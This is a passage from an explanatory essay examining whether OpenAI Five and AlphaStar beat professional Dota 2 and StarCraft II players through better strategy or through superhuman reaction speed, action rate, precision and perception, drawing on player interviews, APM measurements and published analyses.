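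OpenAI Five's heroes also moved around more. Dotabuff's *What Can We Learn From OpenAI* (2019), which analyzes the two games against OG, notes that human players mostly stay in their lanes early on. OpenAI Five looked for chances to send a third hero against two enemies as soon as one of its heroes reached level three. Dotabuff explains that this can help the team because a kill usually earns more than teleporting costs, and the team loses little when one of two heroes leaves a lane, since the other collects all the experience there. The team CDEC, which came second at the 2015 world championship, had played in a similar way.

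OpenAI Five also divided gold differently from human teams, which usually give most of it to one or two heroes, the cores, who become very strong late in the game. The supports help the cores and get little gold themselves. In June 2018 OpenAI Five was giving its supports a lot of early gold and experience, which made the whole team strong sooner. Berner and colleagues say that it later began to concentrate resources in its strongest heroes, as humans do. Even so, Dotabuff found that for the first 15 to 20 minutes of the OG games it shared resources more evenly than human teams do.

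OpenAI's training contributed to this unselfishness. A setting called team spirit determined how much each hero's reward depended on its own success and how much on the team's average. Suppose a hero can take 100 gold or leave it for a teammate, and each piece of gold is worth one point. With team spirit at 0, the hero earns 100 points for taking the gold and nothing for leaving it. With team spirit at 1, it earns 20 points either way. OpenAI raised the setting from 0 to 1 during training. This removed the incentive to be greedy, which a human team can't do by changing a number, though it didn't require the heroes to split gold evenly.

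OpenAI Five's most surprising habit was paying to revive heroes. A dead hero normally has to wait before returning, but the player can spend gold on a buyback to return at once. Humans tend to save this for a crisis. Dotabuff observed that from about level nine, OpenAI Five bought back most of its heroes instantly and sent them to collect more gold and experience. Because no hero was much richer than the rest, none of the buybacks cost too much. In *OpenAI Finals*, Irpan (2019) wondered whether early buybacks had real value or whether the bot was "just playing weird".

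Fans sometimes gave the system credit that belonged to its programmers. One reader of Dotabuff's analysis admired how readily the system bought wards, items that reveal part of the map. Another praised the order in which the hero Viper learned its spells. But nadipity, a member of OpenAI's team answering questions on Reddit, explained that a script decided when to buy wards and healing items, and the order of spells came from hand-written rules too. The network controlled buybacks, but Berner and colleagues thank Adam Michalik for a "buyback saving strategy", which suggests that a person had helped decide when to keep gold in reserve.

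The choice of lane, the sharing of gold and the buybacks don't require fast reactions, so they count as strategy whether or not OpenAI Five's reaction time was fair. Their contribution to the wins is less clear. Dotabuff admired these habits and urged its readers to try them, but concluded that OpenAI Five had beaten OG mostly through correct split-second decisions. For example, OpenAI Five could calculate exactly how much damage a hero would survive and act at once.

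The reaction figures matter for those decisions. OpenAI Five reacted in 217 milliseconds on average, slightly faster than the 250 milliseconds that Berner and colleagues give for people in general. They had trouble finding reliable figures for Dota professionals. Irpan thought OpenAI Five's reactions against OG looked like those of a player with very good mechanics, not superhuman ones.

### What the players said after losing

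The team of commentators and former professionals that played OpenAI Five in August 2018 was struck by how quickly it assessed fights. In PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros*, the player Fogged says that human teams approach an enemy and wonder whether they're stronger, whereas the AI "would just instantly know" and attack. This praises its judgement, but also its speed and access to exact numbers. A teammate described a healing item that arrived and took effect at a precise instant no human could have managed.

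WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity* reports that OG chose an unorthodox line-up for the April 2019 match to exploit weaknesses they thought the system had. The Register's *OpenAI retires its Dota-2 playing bots after crushing e-sport pros* (2019) reports that OG led the first game by 19 kills to 16 after 18 minutes, and that OG's Johan "N0tail" Sundstein thought they had it won. OG lost that game, and the second was one-sided.

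Jesse "JerAx" Vainikka, another OG player, gave the fullest account in LiquidDota's *Jerax interview post OpenAI event*. He praised how the system weighed risks, taking more chances when behind and playing conservatively when ahead. He said it moved around the map so well that OG felt unable to do anything while it kept taking their towers. He also blamed OG for accepting fights that favoured the machine, when against a strong human team they would have avoided the fight and attacked elsewhere. At times, he said, OG assumed the AI must know something they didn't, and later realised that its play hadn't been so clever.

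JerAx and OpenAI disagreed about a moment in the first game when OpenAI Five estimated its chance of winning at 95%, though most people watching thought the game was even. It soon won a big fight and pushed into OG's base. A colleague of nadipity's took this as a sign that the system had its own way of working towards a win. JerAx thought the estimate reflected games against copies of itself and that OG's real chances were much better. One game can't settle this, since a team with only a 60% chance would also have won more often than not. Even an accurate estimate would reflect everything that helps OpenAI Five win, including its precision in fights.

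The players didn't conclude that the AI's strategy was unbeatable. Irpan quotes N0tail as expecting OG to win at least one game out of five, and to win very reliably if they could play 50 games.

### Did people copy the machines?

If humans play better after copying a machine's habit, the habit's value can't depend on superhuman speed or precision. Seeing whether human players benefit from adopting it is therefore a useful test that doesn't require measuring reaction times.

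The best evidence comes from the one-on-one Dota bot of 2017. OpenAI says dozens of professionals trained with it in the months after it beat Dendi. Blitz, a commentator, said it had changed how people thought about one-on-one play, because it played at a fast pace and everyone had adapted to keep up. The bot reacted in 67 milliseconds, so its opponents couldn't match its reflexes, but they could evidently copy some of its approach. However, this last point rests on one person's account, and one-on-one play is a small part of Dota.

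The evidence for full Dota is weaker. When asked what OG might learn from the match, JerAx mentioned the system's focus on objectives and team play, and reported being convinced by the AI that there were better ways to play. JerAx singled out the human habit of leaving supports with too little gold. But JerAx had long believed that human teams divided gold badly, and was describing what players should do, not saying that OG had changed how it played.

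Commenters on Dotabuff's article also gave reasons not to copy OpenAI Five's strategy. The AI played with only 17 heroes, and one commenter argued that its constant group attacks worked because the pool left out heroes who are good at holding off a siege. In the full game, the human habit of concentrating gold on one or two cores might still win. Another commenter suspected that spreading gold evenly works only for a team that coordinates its attacks as well as the AI did.

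The professional StarCraft player TLO said that AlphaStar had shown strategies he hadn't thought of, and that there might be new ways of playing left to explore. This is some evidence of strategic skill, because a professional found the ideas new, but TLO didn't claim to have won games with them.

### Better play at the same speed

OpenAI Five lost both its matches at The International, the Dota world championship, in August 2018, when its reaction time was about 200 milliseconds. It beat OG in April 2019 with a reaction time of 217 milliseconds, so faster reactions can't explain the improvement. OpenAI attributed it to eight times as much training computation, and found that the April version beat the August one in 99.9% of games. That figure overstates the newer version's advantage, because the games used an edition of Dota that the older version hadn't trained on.

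More training could have improved OpenAI Five's aim and timing as well as its plans. An experiment by Berner and colleagues comes closer to isolating planning. They took a trained version and continued its training with different horizons, which set how far into the future rewards still count. With a horizon of H seconds, a reward that arrives t seconds from now counts about e^(−t/H) times as much as an immediate one. A reward six minutes away counted for 14% of its full value at the original horizon of 180 seconds, and would count for 61% at a horizon of 12 minutes.

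Versions trained with longer horizons won more often against the original, up to the longest Berner and colleagues tried, between six and 12 minutes, though the gains got smaller towards the longest horizons. Because this compares versions of the same system, it doesn't matter whether a reaction time of 217 milliseconds is fair to humans. The comparison shows that OpenAI Five learned to take account of consequences several minutes away and that doing so helped it win, but not that it planned better than OG.

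### Why earlier fast bots count in favour of this view

Computer programs had played StarCraft at inhuman speed for years before AlphaStar, but they still couldn't compete with professionals. Vinyals told Lex Fridman that some issued 20,000 to 40,000 actions a minute, compared with 300 to 800 for a very good professional. DeepMind notes that professionals easily beat earlier systems by provoking them into mistakes.

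Vinyals had worked on one of these bots at Berkeley. It followed hand-written rules, such as attacking once it had more than three units and retreating if the enemy had more. Speed is little help to a program if an opponent can exploit such a rule to lure it into a bad fight. Even close control of units requires choices about when to attack, from what direction and how to get away. Knowing this, Vinyals expected AlphaStar to lose 5–0 to TLO.

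So speed alone wasn't enough to beat professionals, and AlphaStar must have had something the earlier bots lacked. The obvious candidate is better decisions. This argument holds even if 280 APM isn't a fair measure of AlphaStar's speed, as long as the older bots were at least as fast, and they were much faster.

But the argument compares AlphaStar with other bots, not with MaNa. Suppose a player's strength is the sum of a score for strategy and a score for mechanics. A professional scores 90 for strategy and 50 for mechanics, a total of 140. An old bot scores 20 and 100, and loses with 120. A new system scores 70 and 80, and wins with 150. It improved on the old bot entirely through better strategy, but it beats the professional because of its mechanics, even though the professional's strategy is still better.

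## The view that inhuman speed and precision won the games

Many critics thought AlphaStar had won its December 2018 games through inhuman speed and precision. They accepted that its strategy was far better than any earlier bot's, but thought it beat MaNa because it controlled its army as no human could. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*, a report for StarCraft fans, noted that AlphaStar had won despite decisions that professionals would consider questionable, such as putting too many workers on its minerals. The critics thought superior control had made up for these decisions, though the decisions may have been better than they looked.

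MaNa largely agreed with the critics. The day after DeepMind broadcast the games, he took part in a Reddit Q&A with TLO, Vinyals and DeepMind's David Silver. Asked whether AlphaStar had won through decisions or mechanics, MaNa chose mechanics. He said that unit control was its best quality, that it had won whenever the two armies were about the same size, and that the games had involved few crucial decisions. DeepMind's announcement had quoted only his praise for AlphaStar's advanced moves and varied strategies. The two opinions could both be right, since a player can use good strategies and still win because of better mechanics.

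### Stalkers against Immortals

The clearest example came in MaNa's fourth game. He had Immortals, the standard counter to Stalkers, but AlphaStar attacked them with a large force of Stalkers. Irpan (2019) describes how AlphaStar wore MaNa's army down until it had destroyed every Immortal and won the game.

AlphaStar divided its Stalkers into three groups, attacked from different sides at once and teleported damaged Stalkers out of danger, as Blue did in the made-up battle, but on three fronts. A human would have to find each damaged Stalker in a crowd, click on it, send it to safety and move the camera to the next group. AlphaStar didn't have to aim a mouse, and this version didn't have to move a camera either. One viewer thought MaNa could have teleported ten groups just as quickly but could never have picked them out of the crowd so precisely.

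The battle counts against the view that AlphaStar won through better strategy. MaNa had the right units to fight AlphaStar's army, which by the game's normal standards gave him the better plan, yet he lost. Irpan was less bothered by this than most viewers because AlphaStar also had to judge when each group should advance or retreat, and did so well. But Irpan admitted it was hard to see how MaNa had a chance against such good unit control.

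Young (2019), in *AI Hasn't Really Mastered StarCraft II*, called AlphaStar groundbreaking but objected that DeepMind had made its speed and perception sound human. One of Young's readers noted that AlphaStar's league opponents were equally fast, and suggested that very good control changes which units are worth building. Stalkers gain more from good control than most units, so they are a good choice when both players are fast.

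If this view is right, AlphaStar's preference for Stalkers was a strategic discovery about the game it had trained on. But MaNa controlled his units more slowly, and at that speed Immortals beat Stalkers. AlphaStar's choice of army therefore doesn't show that it understood StarCraft at human speed better than he did.

### What the January limits allowed

AlphaStar did all this under a cap on its actions. Vinyals gave the exact limits in the Reddit session:

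| Period | Highest average rate allowed | Commands allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Any 5 seconds | 600 APM | 50 |
| Any 15 seconds | 400 APM | 100 |
| Any 30 seconds | 320 APM | 160 |
| Any 60 seconds | 300 APM | 300 |

DeepMind set the limits on how fast its AI could act after consulting TLO and Blizzard, the company that makes StarCraft, and looking at statistics on human play. The limits are looser over short periods because people also speed up when a lot is happening.

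But the limits don't control how AlphaStar uses a burst of commands. In a five-second battle, it can issue 50 commands, a rate of 600 actions per minute (APM), and still have 250 left for the other 55 seconds, an average of about 273 APM. (The 30-second limit would push a few of those 250 to later in the minute.) If running the economy takes only 150 APM during those 55 seconds, the average for the whole minute falls to about 188, which looks slow for a professional, even though AlphaStar still fought the battle at 600.

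The limits also barely restricted bursts shorter than five seconds. AlphaStar could in principle have issued all 50 commands in one second, a rate of 3,000 APM, and then waited for four. Silver said the network took about 50 milliseconds to compute an action, so if it computed them one at a time, it could issue about 20 a second, or 1,200 APM. Irpan suggested restricting these bursts with an extra limit over a period of about one second.

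During the broadcast, the game's own counter showed AlphaStar at 900 actions per minute, and sometimes 1,500, so it seemed to have broken its cap. Vinyals replied that the game counts some actions more than once, while DeepMind had capped its own, simpler count. That is a good answer to the charge, but it doesn't show that AlphaStar's speed was human. The game's counter inflates a human's actions too, and Irpan had never seen a human reach such figures.

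AlphaStar's average delay of 350 milliseconds has a similar weakness. According to Silver, computing the action and exchanging data with the game took about 100 milliseconds, and the other 250 was the average time between observations of the game. The network set the wait before each observation, so it could observe more often when something was happening. One participant in the Reddit session read delays as short as 67 milliseconds off DeepMind's chart. AlphaStar may therefore have reacted much faster than its average in battle, though nobody in the session showed that the short delays were concentrated there.

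### Why human speed figures run high

The human side of the comparison is also flawed, because TLO's average of 678 APM is a very poor measure of how fast he was playing. DeepMind later explained that his average was so high because he used rapid-fire hotkeys and a particular way of assigning units to groups. Both produce many commands with very little effort.

MaNa's figures are more realistic but also include many commands that do nothing. Rick Korzekwa examined them in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, a September 2019 analysis for AI Impacts. In MaNa's second game, AlphaStar looked slower on every measure. It averaged 180 APM to MaNa's 270, and in its fastest five seconds it reached 495 APM to his 615.

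MaNa reached 615 actions per minute early in the game, when little was happening, by switching back and forth between his workers and his main building without giving either an order. Korzekwa wasn't sure why, but guessed that MaNa might have been warming up his fingers or keeping an eye on two things at once. AlphaStar reached 495 near the end, in the fight that probably won it the game. It steered its army into MaNa's base while avoiding vulnerable positions, concentrated its fire on his weakest units and lifted others off the ground to disable them. It also sent a few commands to its own base to keep production going.

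Even useful commands can inflate a human's APM. Korzekwa examined ten seconds in which Serral, one of the best players in the world, reached 600 APM. About a third of his 100 commands in that time came from holding down a key that turned one larva after another into a fighting unit. A keyboard with the right settings can repeat a key 100 times a second, which would register as 6,000 APM.

Korzekwa also tried padding personally, adding pointless clicks during a match against the game's built-in opponent. Korzekwa averaged 130 APM in that match and 50 in an earlier one without the extra clicks, and the two went about equally well. Korzekwa added no extra clicks during combat, so the comparison doesn't show how much they would interfere there.

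### How fast professionals act in battle

Korzekwa therefore compared speeds in combat, where fewer commands are superfluous. The human sample was 15 usable replays of professional matches, with players whom StarCraft fans on Reddit considered exceptionally fast. Korzekwa took about ten five-second peaks in speed from each of these replays and from each of AlphaStar's five wins over MaNa. Roughly half were the fastest moments of the game, regardless of what the player was doing, and the rest came only from combat.

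Outside combat, the professionals often reached 550 to 600 APM. In combat they usually peaked at 200 to 350, though some peaks were higher. The highest seemed to include repeated clicks or orders for new units, so Korzekwa couldn't say with confidence that anyone had passed 400 to 450 through combat commands alone. One player won with a recorded combat APM that never exceeded 215.

Even in the slowest of its five wins, AlphaStar peaked at just under 500 actions per minute (APM) in combat. At 500 APM, a player gives about 42 commands in five seconds, compared with 17 to 29 at the usual human peaks. Korzekwa found 14 cases in which AlphaStar averaged more than 400 APM over five seconds of combat, and six in which it stayed above 500 for more than five seconds. These bursts contained no misclicks or redundant commands.

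Choosing fast players made the test generous to the humans, but Korzekwa listed several ways in which it could have gone wrong:

- The Reddit users may have overlooked faster players.
- Korzekwa, who is not an expert player, had to judge by eye whether a player was mainly fighting.
- The software sometimes placed events a few seconds away from where they happened, which matters when the whole measurement lasts five seconds.
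- Five seconds was itself a somewhat arbitrary choice, and another length might have given different peaks.
- The software left some actions out of its count, including camera movements.

Leaving camera movements out of the count makes the humans look slower than their hands really were, since they had to move the camera and AlphaStar didn't. The sample also mixed different races and maps, while AlphaStar and MaNa always played Protoss against Protoss on one map. If Stalker battles call for more commands than most, part of the gap comes from the type of game. A sample of fast Protoss players in Stalker battles would have been a better comparison.

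Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar probably won through speed, and was comfortable saying that its advantage was large enough to substantially influence the result. But Korzekwa also thought the question was harder to settle than many of DeepMind's critics believed. Korzekwa had expected the analysis to be easy, but found it difficult to separate careful combat commands from all the others.

The measurements are good evidence that AlphaStar was faster than professionals in the fights that mattered, but weaker evidence that it would have lost at human speed. AlphaStar reached nearly 500 APM in its slowest win, though it may not have needed to. It had learned to play under a cap that allowed such bursts, so its training didn't require it to win without them.

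In Korzekwa's informal survey from early 2019, all 20 people who gave usable answers thought that AlphaStar's control of its units in combat was important to the outcome. They rated its peak APM and its freedom from the camera as the most important of 12 possible factors in the MaNa games. But the respondents were mostly Korzekwa's friends and colleagues, and on average they rated their own knowledge of StarCraft at 4.6 out of 10.

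### Pietikäinen's explanation

Aleksi Pietikäinen's critique, which several websites picked up soon after the broadcast, gave much higher figures. According to *Did AlphaStar just click faster?*, a forum post summarising the critique, AlphaStar kept up more than 1,000 APM for five seconds at a time and passed 1,500 for fractions of a second, while the fastest human couldn't stay above 500 for more than a second or two. Pietikäinen took Serral as the fastest human and, in Young's summary, found that AlphaStar could issue two or three times as many commands as Serral in a fight.

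Differences in counting probably explain part of the disagreement with Korzekwa. A figure of 1,000 APM over five seconds can't be DeepMind's count, because DeepMind's software ignored everything above 600. Serral could have kept up 600 APM for ten seconds only if repeated commands count, so Pietikäinen's human limit of 500 presumably leaves them out. If the AlphaStar figure counts some actions twice while the human figure leaves out repeats, the comparison exaggerates the gap. Korzekwa measured both sides with the same software, so the smaller gap is safer to rely on.

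Pietikäinen offered an explanation for why DeepMind had set AlphaStar's action cap so high. According to Boing Boing, AlphaStar picked up the habit of unnecessary clicking from the human games it trained on and couldn't unlearn it. A strict cap would have crippled it, so DeepMind had to allow more actions, and AlphaStar learned strategies that depended on short bursts of superhuman speed.

If AlphaStar were capped at 25 commands in five seconds and wasted 15 of them on pointless clicks, it would have only ten left for the battle. Raising the cap to 50 would leave it 35 useful commands, a reasonable number for a very fast human. But if AlphaStar then learned to stop wasting commands during battles, it could spend all 50 on fighting, 15 more than the higher cap was meant to allow.

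Vinyals's answers on Reddit support the first part of this explanation. He said that AlphaStar often repeated move orders, micromanaged its workers and moved the camera around rapidly early in the game, and that imitation might be the reason. He thought this helped DeepMind's case, because it meant that AlphaStar's rate of effective actions was substantially lower than its APM. But the critics were worried about bursts, not the average rate over a game. DeepMind's later note about those bursts supports the critics, as does Korzekwa's finding that AlphaStar's combat peaks contained no needless actions.

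The second part, that DeepMind raised the cap because AlphaStar couldn't cope with a lower one, is a guess. Vinyals said the values came from human statistics. Pietikäinen thought DeepMind was unable to hold the system to human speed, but Scientific American reports that the company restricted AlphaStar's reflexes before it played on the public European servers. A tighter cap was therefore workable by the summer of 2019, though it may not have been the previous December.

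Pietikäinen also suspected that DeepMind knew its limits had failed. Irpan made a milder complaint, that everything DeepMind said about AlphaStar's speed was true but led viewers to expect a fair fight against something that played like a very good human. Irpan thought that nobody would have been upset if AlphaStar had used thousands of APM from start to finish, because then DeepMind would never have called its speed human. Someone could share this complaint about how DeepMind described the matches while believing that AlphaStar would have won anyway.

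### Precision and perception

A limit on the number of commands does not limit their accuracy. One viewer of the AlphaStar replays thought the extreme Stalker battle was unusual. The viewer said that in most fights, which involved six to ten units, the counter showed about the same command rate for both players, but AlphaStar's clicks were better.

The made-up battle between Red and Blue shows how much accuracy alone can do. Blue wins by pulling back seven soldiers in 12.5 seconds. Even if selecting a soldier and ordering it to move count as two commands, that is only 14 commands, or about 67 APM. Almost any player can click that often, but a human can't choose the right soldier at the right tenth of a second seven times in a row. Of AlphaStar's limits, only the reaction delay might have prevented Blue's retreats, and a player who reads exact health figures can predict when a soldier will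 need to retreat and give the order early.

Irpan notes that knowing enemies' exact health also saves shots. Suppose ten soldiers face a row of enemies with 50 points of health each, and every shot does 10 points of damage. If all ten fire at the same enemy, five shots are wasted. A player who splits the soldiers into two groups of five kills two enemies with each volley instead of one. Humans can see health bars, but they have to estimate the numbers and then select the two groups by hand. DeepMind acknowledged in its announcement that AlphaStar's actions might be more precise than a human's, but didn't measure how much this mattered.

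AlphaStar's input data also helped it notice cloaked units, which the enemy can't target without a special detector. A careful human can spot a faint shimmer where a cloaked unit is moving, but it's easy to miss in the middle of a game. Vinyals explained that AlphaStar at first received no sign of the shimmer, and that DeepMind later added a signal marking any position with a cloaked unit. In one game, MaNa sent in Dark Templar, which are cloaked, and Irpan saw AlphaStar start building detectors the instant they came within its sight. That was the right strategic response, but AlphaStar could make it so early because it didn't have to spot the shimmer itself.

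### Spells and shared information in Dota 2

Critics made a similar case against OpenAI Five after it beat the team of commentators and former professionals in August 2018. The AI researcher Mike Cook viewed the project positively overall. But Canaan and colleagues recount that he pointed to moments when OpenAI Five's heroes interrupted a spell or combined powerful abilities with timing that seemed impossible for humans, despite the system's 200-millisecond delay.

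Irpan gives an example from the match. One of the humans played Axe, a hero who is dangerous at close range. The humans planned to teleport Axe into the middle of the enemy team and cast a spell that forces nearby enemies to attack him, which leaves them open to his teammates. The plan was sound but never had a chance to work, because every time Axe appeared, OpenAI Five immediately cast Hex, which turns its victim into a harmless animal for a few seconds.

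OpenAI Five's 200-millisecond delay gives it a larger advantage than a comparison with the typical human reaction time of 250 milliseconds suggests, because a human who sees Axe appear also has to recognise the threat, choose a spell and move the mouse to the target. If Axe's own spell takes 400 milliseconds to cast, OpenAI Five has 200 milliseconds to spare, while a human who needs 250 milliseconds to react has 150 left for those other steps. Even the best players would sometimes fail to complete them in time.

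One of Young's readers defended OpenAI Five. As the reader remembered it, the system reacted instantly only when it had already seen the enemy coming, and a human concentrating on that enemy with a finger on the right key might have done the same. That is plausible for a single spell, but a human who watches one enemy that closely neglects the other four, while OpenAI Five received new data on every visible hero several times a second.

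In response to the complaint about reflexes, OpenAI said it had seen no evidence that raising the delay from 80 to 200 milliseconds changed how the system played. It concluded that OpenAI Five's strength came more from teamwork and coordination. This is some evidence for OpenAI's view, since a system that depended on reacting within 80 milliseconds should have played worse with the longer delay. But OpenAI gave no measurements, and if 200 milliseconds is still fast enough to stop Axe every time, the change wouldn't have made much difference in fights like that one.

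Critics thought the system had another unfair advantage in teamwork. Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Beating Humans At 'Dota 2' Because It's Basically Cheating* summarises an article by Matthew Gault of the technology site Motherboard, who argued that OpenAI Five won because of restrictions on the game and an "inhuman advantage", not necessarily because it was cleverer. Canaan and colleagues quote the article's comparison of OpenAI Five to "an entire team with programmable mice and telepathy".

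The mention of programmable mice refers to tournament rules. Organisers have disqualified players for using a mouse that performs a series of actions at the press of a button. OpenAI Five could do something similar, because it chose an ability, a target and an exact position as a single action, and could delay that action by one to four frames. A human needs several key presses and an imprecise mouse movement to get the same result.

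The "telepathy" refers to the information that OpenAI Five's heroes shared. The Register (2018) points out that both teams could obtain the same information, but humans had to look around the map for it while OpenAI Five received it all at once. Suppose an enemy hero has 600 points of health, and three heroes nearby have spells ready that do 250, 200 and 200 points of damage. It takes all three spells to kill the enemy. OpenAI Five would already have all these numbers. Three humans would have to check the enemy's health, remember their own damage, tell one another which spells were ready and agree to attack, and by then the enemy might have left.

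OpenAI's reply that its system won through teamwork does little to settle the dispute, because OpenAI Five barely faced a difficulty that human teams must overcome to coordinate well. Its heroes never had to work out what their teammates knew, though the system still had to learn when an attack was worth making and where the heroes should go afterwards.

Motherboard proposed making the system learn from the images on the screen, as people do. This would remove some of the advantage, but Canaan and colleagues argue that such a program would still be much better than a human at judging whether an enemy is within range of a spell. It would probably also be more precise in fights.

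Cook also warned that a system that excels at one part of Dota, such as team fights, can seem better at the whole game than it is. Spectators see it win the fights and assume its other decisions are just as good. In a post that Rock Paper Shotgun's *Clickuorice Allsorts* called a "sanity check", he suggested that researchers might need to rethink the idea of matches between humans and computers.

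The case against OpenAI Five rests on less measurement than the case against AlphaStar. Cook drew on highlights, which show the system's most impressive moments but not how often they decided a game. OpenAI Five lost to paiN Gaming and the Chinese stars later that month with the same delay and the same kind of data, so these advantages weren't enough to beat every strong team. The complaint about information applies to its win over OG as much as to its earlier wins, even though Irpan found its reactions believable by then.

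## The view that speed and strategy cannot be separated

DeepMind's defenders and critics disagree about what won the games, but both assume that a win can be divided into a part due to strategy and a part due to speed. Others reject this division. A former semi-professional player argued that acting fast in StarCraft is a form of thinking, and Canaan and colleagues argue that no match between a human and a machine can be completely fair. Still others thought that AlphaStar was right to exploit its advantages, or that DeepMind should have chosen its limits for some purpose other than fairness.

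### Is fast control a kind of thinking?

In reply to Korzekwa's analysis, the former semi-professional, who had regularly reached Grandmaster and earned money by coaching, argued that skill at StarCraft is the ability to work out very quickly which actions to take. They said a weak player needs seconds to find the next move, while a professional needs milliseconds because, after years of practice, they find the right move by instinct. On this view, AlphaStar controlled its Stalkers better than MaNa because it worked out sooner what each one should do, and the same ability separates professionals from amateurs.

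The main evidence is how fast players can issue commands when they have nothing to decide. MaNa issued about one command every tenth of a second when he was only switching back and forth between his workers and his main building. In combat, the fast professionals in Korzekwa's sample usually peaked at one every 0.17 to 0.3 seconds. If hand speed were the limit, professionals should be able to issue commands just as quickly in combat. The player compared this to speed chess against DeepMind's AlphaZero, where a human loses because the program finds better moves sooner, not because it moves the pieces faster. The player also predicted that an AI with a mouse, a keyboard and human motor control would still make most of AlphaStar's "inhuman" plays.

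But fidgeting is a different task from fighting, because switching between two hotkeys takes no aim, while saving a Stalker means finding it in a moving crowd and clicking on it. The player answered that people can click on predetermined spots fast enough to control individual units, but that test leaves out the searching. The extra time per command in combat could go to deciding, searching or aiming, and aiming at least doesn't seem to involve much thought.

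In *Video Game Telemetry as a Critical Tool*, Thompson, Blair and colleagues (2013) analysed one game from each of 3,360 StarCraft II players at seven levels of skill. They measured how long each player took to act after moving the screen to a new place, a delay that probably reflects perception and decision-making. They tested how well this delay, actions per minute (APM) and 13 other measures could distinguish players two levels apart. The delay was one of the two best predictors in four of the five comparisons. In the fifth, between strong amateurs and professionals, it came fourth, behind APM and two measures of hotkey use. *Robustness of performance during domain change in an esport* bases its main measure of how well someone plays on this delay.

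The semi-professional therefore seems to be right about most players. The evidence for their view is weaker at MaNa's level, where the rate of commands mattered more, but this doesn't refute it, because the sample included only 55 professional games, APM counts pointless commands, and a player may issue commands quickly because they think quickly.

In a later study, *Classic motor chunking theory fails to account for behavioural diversity and speed*, Thompson, McColeman and colleagues (2019) examined why professionals are faster. The weakest players took 1,019 milliseconds per action on average, and professionals took 234. Muscle memory did not seem to explain the gap. Memorised sequences, which experts might run through much as a typist types a common word without thinking about the letters, made up about 20% of actions at every level and saved no time. By the study's rough estimate, they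 could have explained the whole gap if they had grown from 10% of a beginner's actions to 80% of a professional's and saved about a second per action.

Better players also used more varied sequences. This supports the semi-professional's case, because varied sequences suggest that players were making choices more than repeating practiced movements. But players also got faster at actions that were almost useless, such as repeating an order they had just given. Those actions involved no meaningful decision, so some of the improvement must have been in speed alone.

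Precision is even harder to count as thinking. Suppose a player chooses 40 commands correctly in a battle but misclicks one time in 20. The chance of carrying out all 40 without a mistake is 13%. A program that sends the same commands directly to the game carries them all out correctly, though its choices are no better. The semi-professional admitted that some moves are risky for humans because they require exact clicking, but saw this complaint as moving the goalposts, and expected that if DeepMind fixed the action rate, critics would complain about accuracy and then about eyesight. Critics might well do that, but each complaint could still be correct.

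One way to test the argument would be to give MaNa a button that always selected his most damaged Stalker. If the button made him much stronger, then having to find and click on that Stalker had been at least partly holding him back. Tournament organisers ban programmable mice, presumably because aids like this help.

Another commenter thought the two abilities were inseparable in humans for a different reason. A soccer player can decide where to run and then run as fast as possible, but in StarCraft every click is itself a decision, and nobody can click harder. Measuring someone's clicking speed in a separate program wouldn't help, because people speed up and slow down in response to events in the game. This may be why Korzekwa found it difficult to say how fast professionals fight. But the problem is with measuring humans, and the commenter thought a strict enough cap on the machine would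 avoid it.

### Units balanced for human hands

Even if good unit control is thinking, it may not be the kind the matches were meant to test. The semi-professional conceded that AlphaStar hadn't needed to plan ahead or outwit its opponent as much as an equally matched human would, but argued that a professional doesn't need to against a beginner either. They added that researchers interested in planning should pick another game, such as the turn-based Frozen Synapse. That is a large concession, since DeepMind had chosen StarCraft partly to study planning.

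AlphaStar could plan less because Blizzard balanced StarCraft's units for human players. One of Young's readers argued that if two units are equally good with the best human control, one will probably be better with perfect control, and some armies will then be far too powerful.

Suppose good human control makes a nimble unit 10% more effective but does nothing for a sturdy unit of the same price. To balance them, the designers give the nimble unit a basic strength of 91 and the sturdy one 100. Human control then raises the nimble unit to 100, so players have to think about which to build. If perfect control adds 60% instead of 10%, the nimble unit's strength rises to about 145. A machine with perfect control should build it in nearly every game, whatever the enemy builds.

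AlphaStar's style fits this description fairly well. In Irpan's summary, AlphaStar massed Stalkers, added only a few other units, and harassed the enemy with the Stalkers until one big attack could finish the game. Stalkers are available early and can shoot at ground and air units, so an army of them needs few adjustments. Irpan thought that none of AlphaStar's strategies were entirely new, but that it had taken them further than people do.

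The best strategy also depended on the limits of human control in the first StarCraft. UC Santa Cruz's *starcraft ai competition results* (2010) explains that players traditionally stacked their mutalisks, which are flying Zerg units, on top of one another because this made it hard for a human opponent to single out the weaker ones. Berkeley's program departed from this practice. A program can pick its target from a list of units however closely they overlap, so the main reason for stacking them disappears against other programs.

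So the critics of the division are right that the best plan depends on how well a player will carry it out. One StarCraft fan suggested that AlphaStar's habit of building extra workers, for example, might help only in a league where everyone controls Stalkers so well that raiding the workers is the best way to win. The fan thought the habit would more likely be a good idea for humans too if versions trained under different APM limits all developed it.

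Planning and control can depend on each other without being the same skill. A sailor's best route depends on the boat, yet we can compare two sailors by giving them the same boat. *AlphaStar: Impressive for RL progress, not for AGI progress* also gives a reason to think the two skills are separate. It describes AlphaStar's unit control as fantastic but its play as not especially reactive to what opponents were doing. If quick control and strategic skill were one ability, a system with such good control should have adapted better.

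Human players also do much of their strategic thinking without time pressure. *Over the Hill at 24*, a study of age and reaction times in StarCraft II, compares the game to a speed cooking contest in which the cooks can plan their recipes in advance, though it notes that better players also have to disrupt each other's cooking. The semi-professional similarly said that players invent strategies between games and refine them over dozens of practice games. Choosing a strategy is a different skill from executing it quickly, even if a slower player should choose a different strategy.

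### Seven ways for a match to be unfair

Canaan and colleagues object to the idea of a fair match rather than to the distinction between speed and strategy. They list seven dimensions on which a human and a machine can differ. The table applies them to AlphaStar's December 2018 match against MaNa.

| Dimension | What would have to be equal | AlphaStar v. MaNa | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | What each player can perceive | AlphaStar received data on every visible unit; MaNa saw one patch of the map in detail | AlphaStar |
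| Output | Available actions, speed and precision | AlphaStar sent commands straight to the game; MaNa used a mouse and keyboard | AlphaStar |
| Experience | Time spent playing, and under what conditions | AlphaStar had about 200 years of play, all on this map and match-up | AlphaStar |
| Knowledge | Access to what others have worked out | Both had learned from other people's games, but MaNa had none of AlphaStar's to study | AlphaStar |
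| Compute | Computing power, energy or cost | No good common measure | Unclear |
| Psychological | Exposure to fear, fatigue and other moods | Only MaNa could get tired or nervous | Probably AlphaStar |
| Common sense | Knowledge of the world outside the game | Only MaNa had any | MaNa, slightly |

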